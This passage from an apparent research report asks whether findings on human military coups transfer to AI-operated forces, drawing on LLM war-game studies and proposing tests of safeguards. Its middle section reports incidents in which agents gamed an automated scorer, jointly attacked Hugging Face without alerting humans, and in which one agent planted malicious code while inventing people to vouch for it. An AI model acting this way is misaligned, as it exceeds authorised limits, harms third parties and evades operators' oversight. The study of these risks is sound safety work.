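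*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) lists other replications with similar faults. In one, which covered 476 effects from 70 survey experiments, GPT-4 was less accurate for under-represented groups. Another tested 133 effects from 45 studies on Claude 3.5, using more than 19,000 invented personas, and the interaction effects again replicated poorly. In simulated markets, the artificial traders were too alike.

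If coups followed the same pattern, the direction of a coefficient would transfer to AI-operated militaries fairly often, but its size would not. The weakness on interactions is more serious, because much of what matters about coups depends on how factors combine. For example, the link between conscription and coups depended on the type of regime, and a model could get the average link right while missing that difference.

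Games in which players must guess what others will do are a little closer to a coup. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that ChatGPT-4's choices in games of trust, fairness and cooperation are distributed much like people's. Where the two differ, some studies find the model more cooperative and generous. The review also reports that more capable models are more deterministic.

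That loss of variety could make a coup regression inaccurate even if average behaviour matched that of humans. Suppose that officers differ in the chance of success at which they would attempt a coup, with thresholds spread evenly from 40% to 80%. A new presidential guard that lowers the chance from 60% to 55% dissuades the officers whose thresholds lie between those figures, an eighth of the total. The same guard would always dissuade a model with a fixed threshold of 58% and never dissuade one with a fixed threshold of 50%, so a coefficient estimated from human coups would describe neither model.

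*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) goes further, arguing that people and LLMs play standard games differently and that the difference persists across new generations of models and new ways of prompting them. It treats a human decision as a rational calculation plus a correction, and argues that next-word prediction cannot produce a correction of that form. The best-known example is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In the plotter's formula, officers with an equal gain and loss need a 50% chance of success to attempt a coup, or 67% if they count losses double. A model without loss aversion would therefore attempt coups with a chance of success between 50% and 67%, where loss-averse officers would wait.

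The claim about next-word prediction is probably too strong. The review of game studies includes work in which models reproduce the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay for it. Economists usually attribute this effect to loss aversion. But the researchers had given those models their endowments and preferences. Someone would have to do the same for an AI force, and would thereby choose its motives.

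### Models as commanders and advisers

War games are closer to the subject, because the players act as leaders or their advisers in an invented crisis. The games described here show how consistently models behave when force is an option, and a few allow a comparison with people, though none simulates a coup.

The largest and most recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 scenarios by experts in international relations to eight models. It varied the country and the wording and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In half the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five actions, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Of the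 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation, but none did on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons.

A regression with a single variable for AI forces would average over differences between AI models as large as that between ERNIE and GLM, a bit like using one variable for all forces that have officers.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed for 67%. Some of this variation comes from the procedure, since Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options on every run and used a setting that makes a model's output partly random. Even so, the variation does not fit well with the finding that capable models are nearly deterministic, though that finding may hold only for simple games. The variation also means that copies of one model need not all fail together.

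Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, although the scenario was otherwise identical. This could be sound advice for a weak and isolated state, or it could reflect North Korea's reputation in the training text, and the design does not allow us to distinguish the two. A model playing a general in Bolivia might likewise be readier to attempt a coup than one playing a general in Belgium because of the countries' reputations. The human pattern would then appear to carry over to AI systems, but the result would depend on the country's name in the prompt.

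Jensen and colleagues compared models with one another, not with people. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models played out a dispute over Greenland, did the same. It acknowledges that it has no human baseline and that its simulation does not recover "real political psychology".

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with human players. Groups of students at American universities had played four crisis simulations, three geopolitical and one about a wildfire. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models then received the same briefings and menus of actions. In the first round, they chose the same action as the students between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%.

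Those second-round figures are about what guessing would give. Each menu had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The fall from the first round is partly due to the loss of the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement and lasted only one round. There is also no figure for how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other. If that were only 40%, then 33% agreement between models and students would be fairly good. Solopova and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students, and that both models and students chose more severe actions as the crises went on.

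In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models bluffed without being told to. None ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

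In Singh's account, coups are short because people abandon the side they expect to lose. If AI factions generally refused to give in, they would go on fighting, and the seven-day rule that separates successful coups from failed ones would start to look arbitrary. But Payne's models played heads of state, not officers deciding which side to back, and their behaviour depended on details of the scenario, such as whether there was a deadline. When there was no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game against its rivals and GPT-5.2 won none. When there was one, Claude Sonnet 4 won a third of its games and GPT-5.2 won three-quarters. Each rate is based on eight games or fewer.

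Earlier war games gave conflicting results on whether models are more warlike than people. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a December 2023 game in which a human council handling a Taiwan crisis was proactive and at times aggressive, while the AI council's advice was consistently more reactive and defensive. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) also used a Taiwan crisis but found that models could be more aggressive than people.

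Their study is the best comparison with experts. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia, divided them into 48 teams, and had three versions of ChatGPT simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. "About as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant, which is more likely when there are few teams. Even so, the two more capable models resembled the experts less than GPT-3.5 did.

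Lamparth and colleagues also told the models to simulate teams of pacifists and teams of "aggressive sociopaths", and found no significant difference in what the teams did. The simulated discussions had what they call a "farcical harmony". This is a serious defect if the models are used to simulate coup plotters, because plotters who always agree have no coordination problem, and none of them is afraid to be the only one objecting.

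A still earlier experiment suggests why models might depart from the human text they learned from. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented nations through a 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions, and all five were prone to sudden escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the model that escalated most, GPT-4-Base, was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards the answers people prefer. The companies' later training therefore changed the behaviour, and neither companies nor armies have to train models to act like humans. The argument that models will behave like people because they learned from human writing applies best to models without this later training, which nobody would deploy.

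Some differences between models and people may have been due to skill. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning drawn from war games, the weakest of three groups of people scored nearly 29 points higher than the best of three models, DeepSeek R1. Those models are more than a year old and the gap has probably narrowed, but a model that reasons better than officers is also a poor stand-in for them.

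### Joint action that nobody ordered

In war games, players choose from a list of actions that researchers give them. In July 2026, however, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) acted together in ways that nobody had given them as options.

The larger incident began at OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each meant to work in isolation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had begun to communicate on an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI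 models and data sets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to get a passing grade. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break in the way the test required. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, which led to the attack. The investigators had AI systems read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag each agent's reason or reasons for joining.

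| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the scorer was the main reason. No agent in the table wanted office or wealth, and none had prison to fear, but they still acted together. So an AI force's lack of human motives such as ambition would not by itself rule out joint unauthorised action.

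The agents joined at a speed that recalls Singh's coordination game. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part at first, and the share rose to over 90% after one of them showed that a first step worked. In a human army, that kind of rush comes from officers' fear of ending up on the losing side. The agents risked little by joining and expected to learn something useful. Some even took part in experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, to produce information they would never see, whereas human plotters have trouble finding people willing to make that kind of sacrifice.

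The investigators also found no informers. In about 1,300 transcripts, there were between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. If each of 700 participants had had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so was about one in 1,100. Either the chance per agent was far below 1%, or the agents weren't independent. They very likely weren't independent, since nearly all of them were copies of one model, so the 700 are closer to one observation than to 700.

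Restraint was rare, but some agents showed it. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One declined to join because the activity was malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data, and complied when a third agent vetoed this as social engineering.

These findings are tentative. The investigators had six days on site and could not question the research model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts, and they did not have time to check the tags in the table closely. About 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries that agents had produced as experiments. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases. If that training produced the teamwork, coordination among AI systems is partly a design decision,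 and a military developer could make it differently.

The second, smaller incident occurred in late July, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The models had internet access, and the developers' filters against misuse were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs.

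| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Zero incidents in 44 runs is still compatible with a rate of nearly 7%, by the rule of three for events that have not yet occurred. Most of the actions in the Mythos 5 runs came from one agent's sustained effort to slip malicious code into a public software project, so the runs are not nine separate decisions. The agent invented several people to vouch for the code, but a human maintainer refused it.

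The agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials to reuse, which later agents found and used. Human plotters do nothing quite like this. A colonel whose coup fails ends up in prison or abroad, and whoever tries next has to build a new network. In comparisons between countries, the number of years since the last coup attempt is one of the more reliable predictors of another. If an AI force's units could read what earlier units had left behind, that number might measure something else, such as whether anyone had removed the material.

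The two incidents bear on whether AI agents can share an aim that their operators did not give them, and whether they can organise around it. Researchers running coup regressions did not have to establish this for human officers, who were known to be able to do both. The incidents are not evidence about coups as such, because the agents commanded no armed units and had no executive to unseat. They also had no command hierarchy. One agent on the OpenAI board issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed them on, but an agent that ignored them faced nothing like a court martial.

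The nearest military counterpart may be falsified reporting rather than a seizure of power. If an army rewarded its targeting software for confirmed hits, agents like those at OpenAI might work together to corrupt the damage reports. The first sign of trouble would be reports of a war going unexpectedly well, and no list of coups would include the incident.

### How much of this is the test?

Sceptics of such evidence think it reveals more about the tests than about the models. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe war games they ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the AI players set their own aims, they found a way out of the crisis, even after the designers gave one side new tactical weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when that side was given an explicit objective to settle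 the dispute on its own terms. By contrast, Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's games.

League and Dawson don't claim to know which difference mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. Panda and Reddie offer another explanation, that models learn from a literature on nuclear strategy with much on threats and resolve but little on how to back down.

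The two explanations have different consequences for an AI force. If the texts are responsible, a model in an officer's place has learned from a lopsided record of coups, since officers who considered a coup and decided against it seldom write memoirs. If the objective is responsible, the model may be fairly harmless until someone gives it one. That is not very reassuring in an army, where units normally have objectives, and it is least reassuring where a single leader sets them.

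League and Dawson also mention a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Simulated coups would be open to the same problem, because a model may reproduce history from its training data. That data may include the outcome of the July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, or Powell and Thyne's work, which could indicate which countries are expected to have coups. If a model's simulated coups matched the human statistics, the match might come from this data, in which case it would not be evidence that the model and human coup plotters share motives.

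Some people interpret the incidents in a similarly less alarming way. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the OpenAI case a major warning shot. A reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment were useful for this. This is quite close to what the investigators found, and it seems more a description of the danger than a reason to dismiss it. AISI likewise names the difficulty of the task, errors in its own set-up and the open internet connection as contributing causes. But in some runs the agent broke the bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly, and hard tasks, faulty instructions and open networks are also common in war. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed that it was in a fictional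 exercise.

Another objection is that the next model will behave differently, which is surely right for particular behaviours. In AISI's exercise, the share of unsanctioned runs ranged from zero to about one in five across seven models available in the same month, and GPT-3.5's resemblance to human experts did not carry over to its successors. If *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* is correct, some gap between models and people seems more likely to last, but a gap of unknown direction is a weak basis for a forecast.

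A government could replace every decision-maker in an AI force overnight with a software update, and what researchers had learned about the old model's willingness to join a plot would then describe a model no longer in use. A human officer corps takes decades to turn over, so a coefficient fitted to data from the 1990s is still somewhat informative about colonels who were cadets then.

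## What tests could support the transfer, and what would count against it?

One option is to wait until AI forces have a record of their own and compare it with the human one, but the record would have to be very long. Suppose researchers want to know whether a safeguard cuts the yearly risk of a coup attempt in AI forces from 3.5% to 1.8%, the difference that goes with moderate mechanisation among human armies. The number of force-years (one armed force observed for one year) they need in each group is

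n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). With p₁ = 0.035 and p₂ = 0.018, they need about 1,400 force-years with the safeguard and 1,400 without it. If forty countries had AI forces and half of them used the safeguard, this would take seventy years, and the countries would have replaced their software many times by then.

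A record with no coup attempts would also take a long time to become reassuring. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of seeing no attempt in n force-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, and the rule of three approximates it as 3/n. Ruling out the human base rate of 2.5% therefore takes 119 force-years without an attempt, or about twelve years for ten AI forces. Forty force-years without an attempt could not rule out a yearly risk of up to about 7%, and forces with the human rate would have a 36% chance of going that long without one.

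Waiting for a track record could show that AI forces are more dangerous than human ones long before it could show that they are as safe, but only if AI forces actually attempt coups. At the human base rate, the chance of two or more attempts in the first ten force-years is only about 2.5%, so two attempts in that time would be fairly strong evidence of a higher rate. Waiting also tests little except the base rate, because a handful of attempts could not show whether slow growth or rival units matter as much as they did for human forces.

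### Who automates first

The earliest force-years would be the most misleading, because the first states to automate are unlikely to be typical. Suppose half of all states are fragile, with a yearly coup risk of 4.5% under human armies, and half are stable, with a risk of 0.5%, so the average is 2.5%. Suppose also that automation doubles the risk in both groups.

If nine in ten early adopters are stable states, because rich and stable states can afford the machines, the coup rate among AI forces will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9%, or 1.8%, and automation will seem to prevent coups. If four in five are fragile, because rulers who fear their officers are the most eager to replace them, the rate will be 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 1%, or 7.4%, and automation will seem to triple the risk.

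The timing of adoption within a country could also bias the results. If rulers replace officers with AI when the officers are weakest, as Sudduth's findings on coup-proofing suggest, every AI force's record will begin when coup risk is already unusually low. Adjusting for growth, unrest and past coups would again remove only part of this bias.

A defence ministry could avoid much of this bias by choosing at random which brigades receive AI units first. A factory backlog that delayed some deliveries might work nearly as well, provided that no brigade could get its units ahead of its turn. Researchers would then compare brigades within one army, and they would study events smaller than coups because coups are seldom confined to a single brigade.

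### The same game for people and machines

Researchers can also compare people with machines directly by having both play the same coup game, with the same rules and stakes. *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies* (Bausch, 2018) has already done part of the human side of this bridging experiment by testing two models of coup-proofing on groups of people in a laboratory.

In Bausch's game, a group fights a war every round, and its leader picks the general who will command. An abler general is more likely to win, and the whole group shares the benefits. In one version, the general can then try to take the leader's place. Generals from the leader's own subgroup are more loyal, so the leader may have to choose between loyalty and ability. In this version, Bausch fixed the chance of a successful coup at one half, the success rate in Powell and Thyne's list, and a general who tried and failed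 lost a bonus. A second part of the study examined rotating commanders, which stops any one of them from becoming too powerful. For comparison, other groups had a leader whom nobody could replace, or elected their leaders.

Leaders who faced coups were more likely than other leaders to choose loyal commanders and to rotate them, knowingly weakening their own armies. When the loyal general was also the ablest, these leaders picked that general 92.4% of the time, while leaders in the other groups almost always did. Bausch suggests that some leaders no longer trusted a general who had already tried to overthrow them.

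Another of Bausch's results fits poorly with the theories behind coup regressions. Officers in Becker's account weigh a coup's chance of success, but Bausch found only a small, statistically insignificant relationship between that chance and whether a general attempted the coup. If AI players responded sharply to the chance of success, they would fit the theory better than the people did. This would count against transfer, because the regression coefficients come from people. Anyone running the AI half therefore needs to use the human results as the benchmark, not the theory's equations.

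Samples in such studies are also small enough for one person to noticeably affect the results. In Bausch's study, one player made 6 of the elected leaders' 21 poor choices, and the other elected leaders chose well 92% of the time.

In the AI half, models would play the leader and the general with the same payoffs. Researchers would measure how often leaders prefer a loyal general to an able one, how often generals attempt a coup, how both change when coups become possible, and how much players differ. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, shows how small such an experiment can be. Two agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and a game ended at the first attack. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games.

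| Version of the game | Games ending in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known length of 10 periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can exchange messages | 42.5% |

The 22.5-point fall from letting agents exchange messages has a 95% range of roughly 7 to 38 points, if the 80 games per version are independent. Chupilkin does not claim that the results apply to states. The study shows that models respond to the rules of a game, but it had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would respond by the same amount.

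*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people, though in a game about cooperation. Each player in a network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. The researchers gave nine models the rules, payoffs and networks from an earlier experiment on hundreds of people. Llama 4 matched the people best. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as theirs did. In the grid-shaped network, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, and copies of Llama 4 in 29%.

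Cooperation varied much more among people than among copies of the model, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 points. If both followed a bell curve, about one person in forty would cooperate more than 70% of the time, and practically no copy of the model would. A coup needs only a few unusual officers, so a test that compared only averages could pass a model that doesn't reproduce the kind of people who stage coups. Copies of the model also adjusted to their neighbours' behaviour differently from people. Making a fifth of the players act at random improved the fit in some respects, but not in this one.

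Llama 4 was chosen from nine candidates because its average came closest to the human average. A fair bridging experiment would test the system an army intends to deploy, whether or not it resembles people.

Bausch's game leaves out something that matters a great deal in Singh's account of coups. It treats a general and the subordinates he needs as one player, so nobody has to guess who else will join. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, build a model around that guess. Each potential plotter receives a slightly inaccurate signal of the regime's strength, θ, and decides whether to join. The coup succeeds if the share who join is at least θ. Joining a successful coup is worth b, and joining a failed one costs k. As the signals become very accurate, the regime falls whenever

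θ ≤ b / (b + k)

If plotters would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, they bring down any regime that half of them could overthrow. If they would gain three times as much as they would lose, they also bring down regimes that take up to three-quarters of them to overthrow.

Experimenters could raise b or blur the signals and see whether the tipping point moves the same way for people and for AI units. People may not follow the formula either, since Baker and colleagues cite laboratory work that found only limited support for predictions of this kind. When they fit the model to country-years, they assume that an attempt happens whenever plotters would gain from success, however strong the regime is. Under that assumption, no safeguard can deter an attempt by making it likely to fail, which is how counterbalancing is supposed to work. Experimenters do not need the assumption,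 because they can see who considered joining and held back.

The logs of an exercise with AI units would show exactly how many joined a coup attempt, a number needed to estimate how well informed the plotters were. For historical coups, Baker and colleagues have only a rough sorting into broadly supported attempts and narrow conspiracies.

The wording of a test can also determine its result. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People usually settle into taking turns. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every round, but a different way of prompting it improved coordination markedly. Testers should therefore use the same prompts and software as the actual force.

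Differences in rank also matter. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) covers eleven models that shared a resource in groups of four over twelve rounds, a format taken from a human experiment. It reports that adding a dominant agent cut the survival rate by 64.9% on average compared with groups of equals. A bridging experiment among equals would therefore provide little evidence about a leader over AI units.

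### Outcomes that happen more often

Tests can also count events that are more common than coups and that exercises can provoke, such as AI units refusing orders, acting without authority or joining other units in doing so. Suppose units act together without authority in 20% of exercises under one commander and in 10% when rival commanders control them. By the formula above, about 200 exercises of each type would be enough to detect the difference, and a testing office might run them in weeks. It could also repeat them after every software update, which is impossible with data measured in force-years.

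*The Troy Moment* (2026) is one such test. It gives AI agents impossible tasks, claims of authority and information from their peers, and includes experiments on a swarm. A plotter would create some of the same conditions by issuing orders with doubtful authority and reporting that other units had already joined. Impossible tasks and information from peers also played a part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

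Even if a stand-in outcome correlates with coups, it can show whether a safeguard works only if the safeguard changes coup risk through that outcome. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die than those who didn't.

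A drop in refused orders could also mislead an army into thinking its units have become more reliable. Training that halves the number of refusals may make units less likely to refuse an unlawful order, such as one to surround the parliament. Testers would have to count refusals of lawful and unlawful orders separately. A good safeguard should lower the first count and raise the second.

Joint unauthorised action is a better stand-in for coups by the machines themselves, since they could not stage one without it. It is the wrong outcome to count when a human leader uses AI units to stage a coup, because the units could all be following his orders. The relevant outcome there is whether they refuse him.

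An AI system that can tell an exercise from a real crisis may behave differently in each. Testers can partly check this by varying how realistic the exercises are. If the system refuses unlawful orders less often as the exercises become more realistic, the results from the less realistic ones are too optimistic.

Researchers could first test the method on human data. Since the Cline Center's list includes conspiracies, they could fit the same regression to conspiracies and to attempts. If the coefficients agreed, it would be more reasonable to use plots as a stand-in for coups, at least among people. But the boundary between the categories is not firm. One recent version of the list reclassified a December 2022 event in Brazil that it had earlier called an attempted coup. An effective police force also uncovers more plots, so a country could have many recorded conspiracies because its safeguards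 work.

### What would count for and against each result

The ranking of countries, the direction of an effect, its size and its mechanism each need different evidence. For each, the table gives one observation that would support the transfer and one that would count against it.

| Result to transfer | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of countries | A ranking published before automation puts most later plots and attempts among its riskiest countries | Incidents follow the software supplier, whatever the country's rank |
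| Direction of an effect | Separate commanders reduce joint unauthorised action by people and by several unrelated AI models | Separate commanders reduce it among people and increase it among AI units |
| Size of an effect | The effect on AI units stays within a margin set beforehand, including after a software update | The effect varies more between AI models than between human armies |
| Mechanism | Rival units stop deterring plots once plotters get a secret way to communicate, as the theory predicts | Rival units deter plots equally well with or without the secret channel |

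A few real coups could test only one of the human model's results, its ranking of AI forces by coup risk. Suppose researchers rank the forces this way and five coup attempts follow. If the ranking were useless, the chance that four or more of the attempts would fall in the riskiest fifth of forces would be under 1%. The researchers would need to publish the ranking in advance, because someone who chose the predictors after the five attempts could nearly always make a ranking fit. Of the 66 predictors that Gassebner and colleagues tried, about three would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if none had any real connection with coups.

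Laboratory tests are more convincing if researchers register them in advance, naming the model version, the prompts, the number of runs and the outcome to be measured, and stating which result they would accept as a failure. Otherwise they could exclude a model as unrepresentative because it didn't behave like people, or keep rewording the game until the model did.

For the direction of an effect, a reversal would count most against transfer. In Chupilkin's games, adding a third armed agent made an attack more likely, which suggests how a reversal might happen. A government that added a third AI force to prevent a coup might instead get fighting between the forces. But De Bruin found that new guards can provoke human officers too, so a harmful effect among AI units counts against transfer only if people in the same game show the opposite. The reversal should also appear in more than one model,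 because a single model could be the exception. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds differences between companies and between generations of models.

There is some evidence that language models can reproduce the direction of effects found in humans. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested eleven models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management, counting a replication only if the model's results supported both of an experiment's hypotheses. The smallest Qwen model replicated three of the nine, and a much larger one replicated seven. Models that reproduced the effects did not necessarily reproduce the spread of human answers.

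Testing whether a safeguard's effect is the same size in people and AI players takes far more data. Suppose researchers record whether coups occur in groups of people and groups of AI players, with and without the safeguard. With 100 groups in each of the four conditions and coups in about half of them, the estimated difference between the human and AI effects has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, which may be as large as the effect itself. Extra AI games cost little, but even with unlimited AI games, reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 770 human groups per condition. A finding of "no significant difference" from a small study is therefore weak evidence that the effects are the same size.

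Experimenters could replace the people in a game with AI players one seat at a time, to measure how much and in which direction the effects change as machines take over more of a force. Suppose the coefficient on rival units is −0.50 with no AI players, −0.35 when they hold a quarter of the seats and −0.20 when they hold half. If that trend continued in a straight line, the protection from rival units would disappear when AI players held about 83% of the seats. A coefficient that stayed steady as AI players were added would be encouraging, but it could still change abruptly when the last person who could refuse leaves the force. Seats with a veto matter most, so experimenters should replace them early in some runs and late in others.

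### Updating on one result

Bayes' rule shows how far a single experiment should move an analyst. Take the claim that dividing control of an AI force reduces joint unauthorised action, as it does (let us suppose) among people, and an analyst who gives it a 50% chance. A bridging experiment then finds the same direction in AI players as in people. If the claim is true, the experiment would find this 90% of the time. If it is false, it might still do so 40% of the time, because the models may be reproducing published studies of coups. The analyst's new probability is

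(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 69%

Had the experiment found no effect or the opposite one, the probability would have been

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 14%

With these numbers, a failure changes the analyst's estimate much more than a success does. An analyst who starts at 0% or 100% will keep that estimate whatever the experiment finds.

More runs of the same experiment would add little. Even if they raised the 90% to 100%, a success would bring the analyst's estimate to only 71%. The analyst would learn more by disguising the game, removing the names of countries and ranks and any wording that resembles published studies. If that cut the 40% to 20%, a success would bring the estimate to 82%.
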